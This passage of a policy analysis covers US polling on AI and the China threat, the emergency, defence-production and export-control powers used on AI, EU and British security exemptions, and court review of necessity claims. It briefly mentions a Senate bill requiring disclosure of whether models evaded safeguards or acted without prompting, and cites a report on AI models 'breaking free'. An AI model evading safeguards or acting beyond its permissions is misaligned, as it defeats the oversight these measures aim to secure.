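The study can't show whether the threat itself changed anyone's mind, because all three groups read about it. If the warning had raised support for every restriction by half a point in each group, the differences between the groups would be the same. The study needed a fourth group that read nothing about China to measure the threat's effect. The averages in the table also come from people who had just read a list of dangers from China, so they can't serve as a baseline.

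A weak stimulus may also explain the null results, as bin Oslan acknowledges, because few people care what a think tank says. *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?* (2025) describes an experiment with more prominent messengers, in which Americans read real warnings about China from either the Trump or the Biden administration. However, the experiment measured foreign policy preferences and hostility between the parties, so it adds little on civil liberties.

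### The arms-race experiment

An older experiment did ask about AI. It appears in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 survey of American opinion by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford. All respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on surveillance, autonomous weapons and other military systems. Some then read one of three short news articles, which quoted either a senior security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China, Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, or Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

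Respondents then judged two policies separately. One was to invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both, and agreement with one barely predicted agreement with the other (correlation −0.05).

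The call to stay ahead of China had no detectable effect. Only the article warning that the race could lead to war did, and it reduced support for military investment, by 27% according to GovAI. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and most respondents had probably thought little about AI. Like bin Oslan's, it also lacks a comparison group that hadn't read about an arms race, because even the people who saw no article had.

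### Wanting both the lead and the rules

Recent polls seem to contradict each other. In spring 2025 the research organisation RAND surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, using its own income and philanthropic gifts to fund the work. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% rated the importance of the United States being the world leader in developing and using AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, including 37% who chose 10, "critical to U.S. national interest". When asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 72% again chose 6 or higher, including 38% who chose 10.

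The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026 and names no outside sponsor. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority would rather have stricter rules for AI, even if that meant "potentially ceding the lead in AI to China". Republicans were less supportive than Democrats and independents, but more of them favoured the stricter rules than opposed them. In March 2025, the firm had found a similar majority among 2,299 voters for rules that might make American companies less competitive globally. Most voters in that earlier survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

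These answers are compatible, because people can want to win a race and still refuse a particular sacrifice to win it. RAND asked how important leadership was without mentioning any tradeoff, and most people will call a desirable thing important when asked that way. RAND's results therefore don't support its conclusion that the public thinks winning should be "a top national priority", because nobody had to rank it against safety, jobs or privacy. Change Research did include a tradeoff, but a mild one, since respondents who read "potentially" could still hope that America would keep its lead. Voters might answer differently if the alternative were certain Chinese military superiority.

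A forced choice also imposes a trade-off that people may not believe in. Someone who thinks strict rules make AI more reliable, and so help the country that adopts them, will pick the stricter rules without meaning to give anything up. GovAI's respondents could support both policies, and often did not treat them as alternatives.

The way a poll describes each option can affect the answers as much as the trade-off itself. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for more caution, polled 1,040 Americans. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. But the pollsters described the careful approach as one that kept dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a respondent who worried mainly about national security could easily choose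 it. A sponsor who wanted the opposite result might have asked people to choose between American leadership and more paperwork for companies.

The polls show that many voters reject the Chinese threat as a reason to loosen rules on companies, but they are weaker evidence of whether voters would accept new government powers. In the 2024 poll, 63% wanted to ban the export of powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. Such a ban would mostly affect companies and foreigners, and ordinary voters would hardly notice it.

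A survey by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, comes closer to the question of emergency powers. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 45% of Americans opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply with the government, while 35% supported it. Republicans supported it by 54% to 29%, and Democrats opposed it by 57% to 28%. This split fits bin Oslan's explanation, since a Republican is in the White House, but Republicans may simply be more willing to use such laws for security. The survey also found that 70% agreed that using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.

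People also care which agency would use a power. In June 2026 YouGov asked 1,003 American adults how often technology companies should hand over customers' data when government agencies request it (*Privacy and Government Surveillance*, 2026). 35% said always or usually for the FBI, compared with 27% for the immigration agency ICE, and 16% said never for the FBI, compared with 31% for ICE. A government that asks for AI powers to counter China should expect support to vary in a similar way with the agency that would hold them.

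### The missing experiment

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly varied whether participants were presented with a Chinese threat and then measured their support for AI surveillance, autonomous weapons or government secrecy. Several studies come close, but they usually vary the technology or its use rather than the threat.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) uses a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, Taiwan and Spain, to compare support for different military uses of AI, from logistics to autonomous lethal weapons. Taiwan faces a far more immediate threat from China than Spain does, but comparing their answers would not isolate the effect of that threat, because the countries differ in many other ways. In *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022*, Karpa describes an experiment about a government platform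 that would combine facial recognition, video and official databases to identify lawbreakers. Some respondents learned that it could also identify people at an unauthorised protest. The experiment varied whom the state would watch and did not involve a foreign threat.

Older evidence suggests that the justification for a weapon can greatly affect public support for it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2015 American experiment on autonomous weapons. Support was 41% when researchers presented the weapons as offensive and no more effective than existing ones, and 61% when they presented them as more effective and as protection for American soldiers. Because the weapons' stated purpose and effectiveness changed together, people may have responded to the soldiers' safety, the better performance or both.

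A rival's behaviour also seems to matter. Gallup found that Americans' support for developing AI-enabled weapons depends on whether other nations develop them first. In the same survey, four in ten thought AI-enabled attacks by foreign governments were very likely within two decades, and another 44% thought them somewhat likely. This is the best survey evidence that a foreign threat could make people more willing to accept military AI. But respondents were predicting their own opinions in a hypothetical situation, and such predictions can be wrong.

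Concern about military AI doesn't always lead people to favour national solutions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries, including China and the United States. Respondents judged proposed AI rules with different features. They preferred international to national regulation, and the preference was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing. One might expect the reverse if the public saw military AI only as a contest between states.

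A proper test would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a warning about Chinese AI, an equally long text on a neutral subject, or nothing, then ask them all about specific measures such as AI analysis of citizens' messages, weapons that select targets without human approval, or secret government control of a model's release. *Bridging Partisan Divisions over Antiterrorism Policies* (Malhotra and Popp, 2012) used this general approach for terrorism, experimentally changing how likely people thought another attack was. Researchers would have to interview the same people again some months later to learn whether the reaction lasts.

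Even a good experiment might find little effect, because most Americans already say they would be concerned about Chinese leadership in AI, and reading another paragraph about it may add nothing to years of news coverage. A null result would then mean only that one more warning doesn't change opinion. Earlier warnings could still have changed it a great deal. The experiment also could not reproduce the effect of a real event, such as a Chinese cyberattack that used AI to shut down hospitals.

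### Legislators and companies

Citizens often have little say when a government acquires new powers. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers, on 26 October 2001. Davis and Silver began their interviews about three weeks later and found that most people opposed government monitoring of phone and email conversations. Congress had accepted the case for new powers without waiting to learn whether the public did. In later surveys, 62% of Davis's respondents thought the act would increase security. People can dislike particular powers and still approve of the law that contains them, especially when its supporters describe it as protection.

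The failure of the federal ban on state AI laws showed that legislators don't always accept a security argument. Polls may have encouraged some of the ban's opponents, but legislators give little weight to a preference unless voters care enough to change their vote over it. Congress can fail to pass strict rules that a majority wants, just as it expanded surveillance that a majority opposed.

For some measures, the government mainly needs the cooperation of companies. It may want a developer to build a military version of a model, share information about its users or keep a dangerous capability secret. Executives can agree to this in a contract, and the public may not find out for years. Executives have their own reasons to accept or resist a security claim, including revenue, legal risk and the views of their staff, which have little to do with what voters think. Judges are another audience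 for security claims, and they can demand evidence.

Neither the military nor AI companies could claim much public trust for a private arrangement. When ITIF asked Americans whom they trusted most on AI decisions, 14% chose the military and 14% chose AI companies. An independent scientific or ethics board did best, with 22%, and a quarter weren't sure.

People may support a security claim in polls and still use the products it warns against. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores, and a third of American adults reported using TikTok despite repeated calls to ban it on security grounds. RAND mentions both facts alongside its finding that most Americans would be concerned about Chinese leadership in AI. Many people who downloaded DeepSeek may have shared that concern but thought their own use made no difference. To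 stop people from using these apps, a government would need to restrict them by law or persuade the app stores to remove them.

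## Which powers the security claim opens

An American president can usually act on AI in the name of security without asking Congress for new powers. Some existing laws apply once the president declares an emergency, and others require only an official decision that national defence or security calls for action. The four laws in the table cover most of what the US government has done about AI.

| Law | Trigger | Finding required | What it allows | Who can stop it |
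|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (1976) | The president declares an emergency | None, but he must name the powers he will use | Opens powers in other statutes | Congress, by a resolution he can veto; courts |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | A declared emergency | An "unusual and extraordinary threat" largely from abroad | Blocking foreign property and transactions | Congress, by ending the emergency; courts |
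| Defense Production Act (1950) | The president judges action necessary for national defence | Further findings for some powers | Priority contracts, subsidies and loans, demands for information | Congress, by letting it expire or withholding money; courts |
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | A decision by the Commerce Department | None about any particular emergency | Licences for exports of goods, software and know-how | Congress, by a new law; courts, on narrow grounds |

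None of these laws requires the president to show that the nation's survival is at stake, so he can make that claim in public while relying on a much weaker one in law.

### An emergency over investment

The National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency. The president signs a declaration, publishes it in the Federal Register and sends it to Congress, and more than a hundred powers in other statutes become available. The declaration lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner, but since the Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes in 1983, the president can veto the resolution. Ending an emergency against his wishes therefore usually takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

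The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the most heavily used statute that an emergency declaration makes available. It lets the president freeze foreign-owned property and forbid dealings with foreign countries, companies or people. But it exempts personal communications and "informational materials" such as books and films, which is partly why federal judges blocked Donald Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs.

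Joe Biden used both laws in August 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, advanced chips and quantum technology. His order declared a national emergency over China's efforts to develop technologies for military, intelligence and surveillance purposes. The government already reviewed foreign investment in the United States, but Biden was worried about American investors giving Chinese companies money, management help and business contacts.

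The Treasury's rules, which took effect in January 2025, forbid Americans to invest in Chinese developers of AI intended for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. They also forbid investment in Chinese developers of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, or 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological sequences. Investors must notify the Treasury about some less powerful systems. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

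The order described China's efforts as a long-term strategy, which fits awkwardly with a law about "unusual and extraordinary" threats, because a rivalry that may last for decades is more like a permanent condition than an emergency. But the law does not say how sudden a threat must be, and Congress evidently agreed with the policy. In December 2025 it wrote a broader investment programme into the annual defence act, adding more technologies and countries such as Russia and Iran. The Treasury has until March 2027 to issue the new rules. Once it does, the restrictions will have a legal basis that needs no yearly renewal.

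### Power plants for data centres

Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He said the country's energy supply was inadequate and left it exposed to hostile foreign actors. The Interior Department then introduced emergency procedures that cut some environmental reviews of energy projects to 14 days and more detailed ones to 28.

In another order, signed in April 2025, he named AI data centres as a cause of rapidly rising electricity demand and told the energy secretary to make more use of section 202(c) of the 1935 Federal Power Act. That section lets the secretary order a plant to generate electricity after finding an emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of generating capacity. An order that conflicts with environmental rules lasts at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it.

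The first plant was the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which its owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close on 31 May 2025. Eight days before the closure, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, ordered it to stay open. Neither the company nor the regional grid operator had asked him to. He then renewed the order repeatedly and issued similar ones for plants in other states. Consumers Energy put the net cost of running Campbell at $80 million by the end of September 2025, and electricity customers across much of the Midwest share that cost. Michigan's attorney general and environmental groups challenged the orders in court.

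The plant orders don't legally depend on the January declaration, although it made this policy look like a response to a national emergency. Wright made his own finding under the older law, so he could keep issuing them even if the national emergency lapsed. The orders keep generators connected to a grid that serves everyone, and they cannot direct electricity to a data centre.

The case for the orders is that data centres can be built much faster than new power plants, which take years. Keeping an old plant open for another year may be an inexpensive way to reduce the risk of blackouts. But utilities plan closures years ahead under regulators' oversight, and the grid operator can object. If it has not objected, the case that there is a sudden emergency is weaker. If the shortage will last as long as the AI boom, legislators have time to decide who should pay for more capacity.

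### Directing industry without a declaration

Congress passed the Defense Production Act for the Korean War. The original act also let the president requisition property, cap prices and wages, and settle labour disputes, but Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress let those powers expire in 1953. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* describes uses of the remaining powers that range from expanding missile production to speeding up deliveries of baby formula.

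Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the president can require companies to accept government contracts and complete them before other work. He could, for instance, put a Pentagon order for computing capacity ahead of a cloud company's commercial customers. He needs only to consider the order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The agency also lists a stricter finding, that the material is scarce and essential to defence and that the government cannot get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The act itself requires this finding for controlling general distribution in the civilian market, so a priority order for a single contract may not need it.

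In February 2026 Pentagon officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without the company's restrictions on military use, but they designated the company a supply-chain risk instead. The act's drafters were thinking of steel and aircraft parts. The government's power under the act to move an existing order up the queue is much clearer than its power to make a company retrain a model or drop its terms of use.

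Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies rather than powers of command. The president must normally make a formal determination first and notify Congress of amounts above $50 million. During a declared national emergency, he can waive the notice requirement for loans and loan guarantees. An emergency declared for another purpose can therefore loosen the controls in this law, which doesn't itself require a declaration.

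Congress has also broadened the definition of national defence over the years and designated energy as a strategic and critical material under Title I, according to testimony published by the House Financial Services Committee (2025). In April 2026 Trump determined that natural gas pipelines, processing and storage were essential to national defence. By October his administration was putting money from the act into a pipeline to carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Critics such as Grabow, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Defense Production Act* (2026), say the law has become "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" under both parties.

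Biden's reporting duty for AI developers relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, not on contracts or subsidies. Section 705 lets the government demand information from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can meet defence needs. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for those trained mainly on biological data. Developers had to report their training plans, their test results and how they protected model weights. The duty did not allow the government to make them change a model or delay its release.

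The Commerce Department began to apply the duty in January 2024. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the tests did not yet have a common standard. White House adviser Ben Buchanan nevertheless said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". That aim concerns consumer protection as much as defence, and critics thought the administration was stretching a law about industrial production to regulate software.

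In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but did not finish it before Trump revoked Biden's order. The reporting duty rested on that order, so the revocation ended it. Section 705 remained in force, and a later president could use it to impose a similar duty without asking Congress.

He could do so only while the act is in force. Most of it has an expiry date, and those parts lapsed in October and November 2025. During the lapse, agencies could not issue new contracts with priority status, although the law firm Haynes Boone thought they could arguably still place priority orders under existing ones. Congress revived the act and then, in a stopgap funding law, moved its expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026, according to the text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The Senate passed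 that law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026), so there was little sign that the powers themselves were in dispute.

A House bill would renew the act until September 2031 and limit the president's use of Title I to addressing a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill in April by 41 votes to 0, but by mid-August the Senate had no companion bill. The change would force a president to take a public step that he can now skip, but it would be a weak barrier, since he decides what counts as a national emergency and may be able to cite one already declared.

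### Export licences

Export controls began as security policy. After an older export statute lapsed in 2001, presidents kept the controls in force for most of the next 17 years by declaring an emergency and renewing it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 then gave the controls a permanent legal basis.

The Commerce Department decides which products need an export licence, and for which countries and buyers. It can publish a general rule, as it did with the chip restrictions of October 2022, or write privately to a single company to say that it now needs a licence. The 2018 act exempts these decisions from most of the usual requirements for public notice and comment, and from the statute companies ordinarily use to challenge agencies in court. A company can still argue that an official violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers under the act.

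The government can change the terms quickly, as it did with Nvidia. In April 2025 it required a licence for sales of the company's H20 chip to China, although Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with earlier rules. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. In August the administration agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. Critics pointed out that the 2018 act forbids fees for licence applications. It was also hard to see how a payment would reduce any danger the chips posed to national security.

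Controls on models themselves have barely started. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The government still has the power to control exports, which covers some transfers within the United States. Giving a foreign national in California access to controlled technology, for example, can count as an export to that person's country. AI companies employ many foreign researchers and serve customers around the world, so a licence requirement for one developer's models could disrupt its work at home as well as abroad.

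### Contracts, pledges and threats

The government can also use its purchasing to get what it wants from AI companies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies. In May 2026 it made new agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their systems on classified networks "for lawful operational use". It left out Anthropic, with which it was in dispute over limits on military use (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). No company has a general right to a government contract, and the others could see that refusing the Pentagon's terms might lose them contracts.

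The bill in Vincent's title, by the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, would use the same leverage to get safety information from companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. These companies would have to disclose who has access to model weights, how the weights are protected, and whether their models have evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have to report a national security incident, such as a theft of weights, within 72 hours and a serious vulnerability within seven days.

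Much of this resembles Biden's reporting duty, and some of it goes further. The main difference is that a developer could avoid it by not selling to the Pentagon, whereas Biden's duty depended on the size of the model. If Congress passes it, though, the next president will not be able to cancel it by executive order.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety, with no statute behind it. The companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls", hire independent auditors to check them, and have a committee of each board review the results. They already did some of these things or had previously promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'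 AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

The accord leaves room for Congress to turn the steps into law later. For now, the United States will stick to self-regulation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the public should trust companies so much to police themselves. Trump had his own reason to avoid binding rules. On the same day, he described AI as a race with China that had no "second place" and promised never to "stifle" the technology.

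Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. He had recently ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026), and are supposed to coordinate the government's work on AI and its dealings with companies, consumers and religious groups.

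*Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) pointed out that Trump did not specify the Force's powers or outline any oversight of it. A presidential announcement cannot give the Force legal authority that Congress has not granted. But its leaders have authority of their own. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and Michael has a say in what the Pentagon buys. A request from the Force may therefore carry weight even if the Force can't issue orders.

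Later in October, Michael openly threatened to use export controls and other executive tools to check AI companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, issues export licences, so he could not do this alone. The threat could still work, because a company might give way to avoid a licence decision.

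Using export controls against a company because it refuses to cooperate with Washington also changes their purpose. The usual argument for requiring a licence is that a particular product would help a foreign military. A refusal to cooperate may be relevant to that risk if, for example, the developer won't fix weak security around its model's weights. But a dispute over contract terms or access for the American military does not make the model more useful to China.

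### Why quieter measures face less scrutiny

Measures taken in the name of AI security fall into three groups: declared emergencies, ordinary laws that give officials more discretion on security grounds, and informal pressure. A declared emergency is the easiest to notice, and the checks on it are public, though they may fail. The president must publish the declaration, name the statutes he is using, report to Congress on spending, and decide every year whether to continue the emergency. Members of Congress can force a vote on ending it.

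Ordinary laws often require no public step. A department may write its finding in a few lines, based on classified information, about a single plant or product. Few people besides the company hear of it, and the company may need the department's approval again next month. Export controls show the problem most clearly, since Congress deliberately removed several of the usual checks. It had reason to, because public notice weeks in advance would let a Chinese buyer stock up on chips before a ban.

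Ordinary legislation can still provide good scrutiny, because legislators debate it and can attach conditions and an expiry date. The Defense Production Act needs regular renewal and lapsed in 2025, while the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 has no expiry date. Whether a law is labelled ordinary or emergency therefore matters less than whether it requires someone to publish a reason for using its powers and lets someone else reject that reason.

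When the government relies on informal pressure, there may be no order for a judge to review. If a company changes a model after a phone call from the White House, only the company could easily complain, and it has chosen to comply. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures while lawmakers criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Some secrecy is sensible, because a published list of a model's weaknesses would help attackers, but Congress could get the details in confidence.

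Companies can adopt voluntary agreements in weeks and correct them when the technology changes, and officials learn things that a hostile company would hide. But an outsider can't easily tell a free agreement from one made under threat. Michael's remarks, which came within weeks of the accord, make it harder to regard the companies' later cooperation as simply voluntary.

### Exceptions in Europe and Britain

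In the European Union's AI Act, the security claim works only as an exemption. The act bans some uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for others. Article 2 excludes systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The system's purpose is enough to exempt it, without anyone having to declare an emergency or show that a threat exists.

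The exclusion follows from the EU's treaties, which leave national security to each member state. A French intelligence service's use of AI is therefore subject to French law, French courts and European human-rights law, but not to the AI Act. The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so if a company sells the same facial-recognition system to an intelligence service and to ordinary police, the police version must comply with the Act. This limit is harder to apply when one agency does both intelligence and police work.

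Article 46 of the act is closer to a proper emergency power than the broad exclusion in Article 2, and it has far more safeguards. It allows a national regulator to let a high-risk system into use before the normal checks are complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The permission is temporary, and the checks must continue. In an urgent case, the police can start using a system without permission but must apply without delay. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results.

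Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 restrains companies by requiring a buyer to notify the government before acquiring more than 25% of a company that does certain sensitive work, including some kinds of AI. Ministers can also examine other deals, including sales or licences of technology, if they reasonably suspect a national security risk. They have 30 working days to decide whether to examine a deal more closely, then another 30 for the assessment, which they can extend.

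To block a deal or impose conditions, the minister must conclude that a risk to national security probably exists and reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate. None of the four American laws in the table contains such a general test. In July 2022 the British government used the act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, because the technology could have had military uses. The government did not have to declare an emergency or call China a threat to Britain's survival.

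The act does not define national security, and published orders usually give only brief reasons. Companies have just 28 days to ask a court for judicial review, and a judge may hear sensitive evidence without them. Even so, a company that receives a British order knows which test the minister had to meet and when the decision was due, whereas Michael offered AI companies neither a test nor a deadline.

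### Restraining companies and freeing them

The same claim about security has supported restrictions on AI companies and relief from them.

| Measure | Type | Effect on AI companies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on investment in Chinese technology | Declared emergency | Restrains investors | Statutory replacement due by March 2027 |
| Faster reviews of energy projects | Declared emergency | Helps data centres get power | Introduced in April 2025 |
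| Orders to keep power plants open | Ordinary law | Helps data centres; restrains plant owners | Issued for up to 90 days at a time |
| Biden's reporting duty | Ordinary law | Restrained developers | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Chip export controls | Ordinary law | Restrains chip makers | No expiry date; terms change often |
| September 2026 accord | Informal | Promises of self-restraint instead of rules | Voluntary |
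| Threat of export controls | Informal | Would restrain uncooperative developers | No published order |
| EU national security exclusion | Ordinary law | Frees military and intelligence systems from the AI Act | In force |
| British investment screening | Ordinary law | Restrains buyers and sellers of companies and technology | In force |

These effects can be compatible. A government that aims to stay ahead can both keep advanced chips from China and build power plants at home. The conflict is over safety rules, which the Biden administration introduced and the Trump administration removed, both citing security.

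The second Trump administration has removed general rules while keeping its power to pressure individual companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Developers save the cost of compliance but lose some protection. A published rule applies to every developer above a threshold, and each can work out in advance what it must do. Under an informal arrangement, a developer has to guess what officials will regard as cooperation, and a rival with better connections may get easier terms.

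## How courts test a government's claim of necessity

Companies and citizens who think the government has overstated a danger can go to court. Judges can examine whether any law gave officials the power they used, whether the danger exists, whether the measure goes further than it must, and whether officials have given their real reason. American judges are most comfortable ruling on legal power, but they are very reluctant to contradict officials about the danger. European judges work from a treaty that sets conditions for an emergency, and they examine the measure more closely.

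### Korematsu and the hidden evidence

In February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt authorised the army to remove anyone it chose from designated military areas. His order named no group, but the army used it to remove some 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast and held most of them in camps without charges or hearings. About two-thirds were American citizens. A court convicted Fred Korematsu, a 23-year-old welder born in California, for refusing to go.

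The Supreme Court upheld Fred Korematsu's conviction by 6 votes to 3 in December 1944. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that courts must give restrictions on a single race "the most rigid scrutiny", but his opinion accepted with very little scrutiny the army's conclusion that it could not quickly separate disloyal people from loyal ones.

Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting, used the army's timeline to question whether it had lacked time for individual hearings. The army issued its first exclusion order nearly four months after Pearl Harbor and removed the last people almost eleven months after the attack. That was enough time to build camps, and probably enough to hold hearings. Murphy noted that British tribunals had examined about 74,000 Germans and Austrians individually in six months and interned only 2,000.

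The justices had not seen all the evidence. General John DeWitt, who ordered the removal, had reported illegal radio transmissions and signals from the shore to enemy ships. The FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had investigated and rejected these claims. Two Justice Department lawyers tried to alert the Court in a footnote, but their superiors weakened it until it no longer revealed the conflict. In the first version of his report, DeWitt had also written that lack of time was not the problem, because he thought nobody could ever tell which Japanese Americans were loyal. The government was arguing in court that there had been too little time to find out. The War Department rewrote the passage and burned copies of the original.

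Researchers found a surviving copy and the lawyers' memos in the early 1980s, and in 1983 a federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction. Congress apologised in 1988 and paid each survivor $20,000. The Supreme Court did not disown the decision until 2018, when Chief Justice John Roberts called it "gravely wrong the day it was decided".

Roberts wrote those words in *Trump v. Hawaii*, while upholding a ban on entry from several mostly Muslim countries. The government had based the ban partly on an agency review that it refused to release. Justice Sonia Sotomayor accused the majority of repeating the Court's mistake in *Korematsu*. The cases differ because the ban applied to foreigners seeking entry, over whom presidents have wider power. But the Court again asked for little more than a plausible security reason.

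A judge reviewing a claim about Chinese AI could face the same problem as the Court in 1944. Much of the evidence is likely to be classified, and the judge would depend on the government's own lawyers to disclose whether any agency disagreed.

### Steel mills and the question of authority

Justice Robert Jackson also dissented in *Korematsu*. He doubted that judges could ever assess a military claim of necessity, and he warned that a ruling approving one would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for later governments to use. Eight years later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, he asked whether Congress had authorised or forbidden the president's action, a question judges could answer without knowing anything about military strategy.

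In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman feared that an imminent steelworkers' strike would leave the army short of weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. Within eight weeks the Supreme Court ruled against him by 6 votes to 3. The majority held that a president's power to seize private property must come from Congress or the Constitution. It found no basis for Truman's order in either, so it did not need to decide whether the danger was real.

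Congress had given President Truman other ways to deal with the 1952 steel strike. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, he could have asked a court to postpone the strike for 80 days. While debating that law, Congress had rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants. At the time, the Defense Production Act also allowed the government to requisition property, but the government's lawyers called the procedure too cumbersome for the crisis.

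Jackson agreed with the majority and added a scheme that judges still use. It ranks presidential power by what Congress has done.

| What Congress has done | The president's power | A possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action | At its greatest | Requiring licences to export advanced chips |
| Neither authorised nor forbidden it | Uncertain, in a "zone of twilight" | Telling agencies which AI models to use, where no procurement law applies |
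| Opposed it, openly or by implication | At its lowest | Charging for export licences although the law forbids fees |

Jackson put the steel seizure in the bottom row. He also suspected that the founders left general emergency powers out of the Constitution because such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

A president who tried to seize an AI company's data centres or model weights today would be in much the same position as Truman, or a slightly worse one, because the Defense Production Act no longer contains a requisition power. Youngstown is far less useful against a president who acts under one of the broad statutes Congress has passed since, and a president can usually cite one. The judge then has to decide what the statute covers.

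### Tariffs under an emergency law

The Supreme Court decided that kind of case in *Learning Resources v. Trump* on 20 February 2026. Trump had declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits, then used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The act lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. The Court held, by 6 votes to 3, that these words do not include a power to tax.

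Roberts wrote that Congress has always controlled taxation and that no earlier president had read this law as allowing tariffs. He and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett added that a president who claims a power of such economic importance needs clear permission from Congress, even under an emergency statute. The three liberal justices thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to decide the case. In dissent, Justice Brett Kavanaugh found it odd that a president could block all imports from a country under this law but could not charge a one-dollar tariff on them.

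The ruling leaves the president's main powers over AI in place. A president cannot use the emergency law to put a tariff on imported chips or servers, but he can still use it to forbid dealings with Chinese AI companies, because the act expressly allows him to "prevent or prohibit" transactions in foreign property. Biden's limits on investment therefore look safe. When one statute is unavailable, a president can often use another. In January 2026 Trump had already imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced AI chips under a 1962 trade law, which the ruling did not affect.

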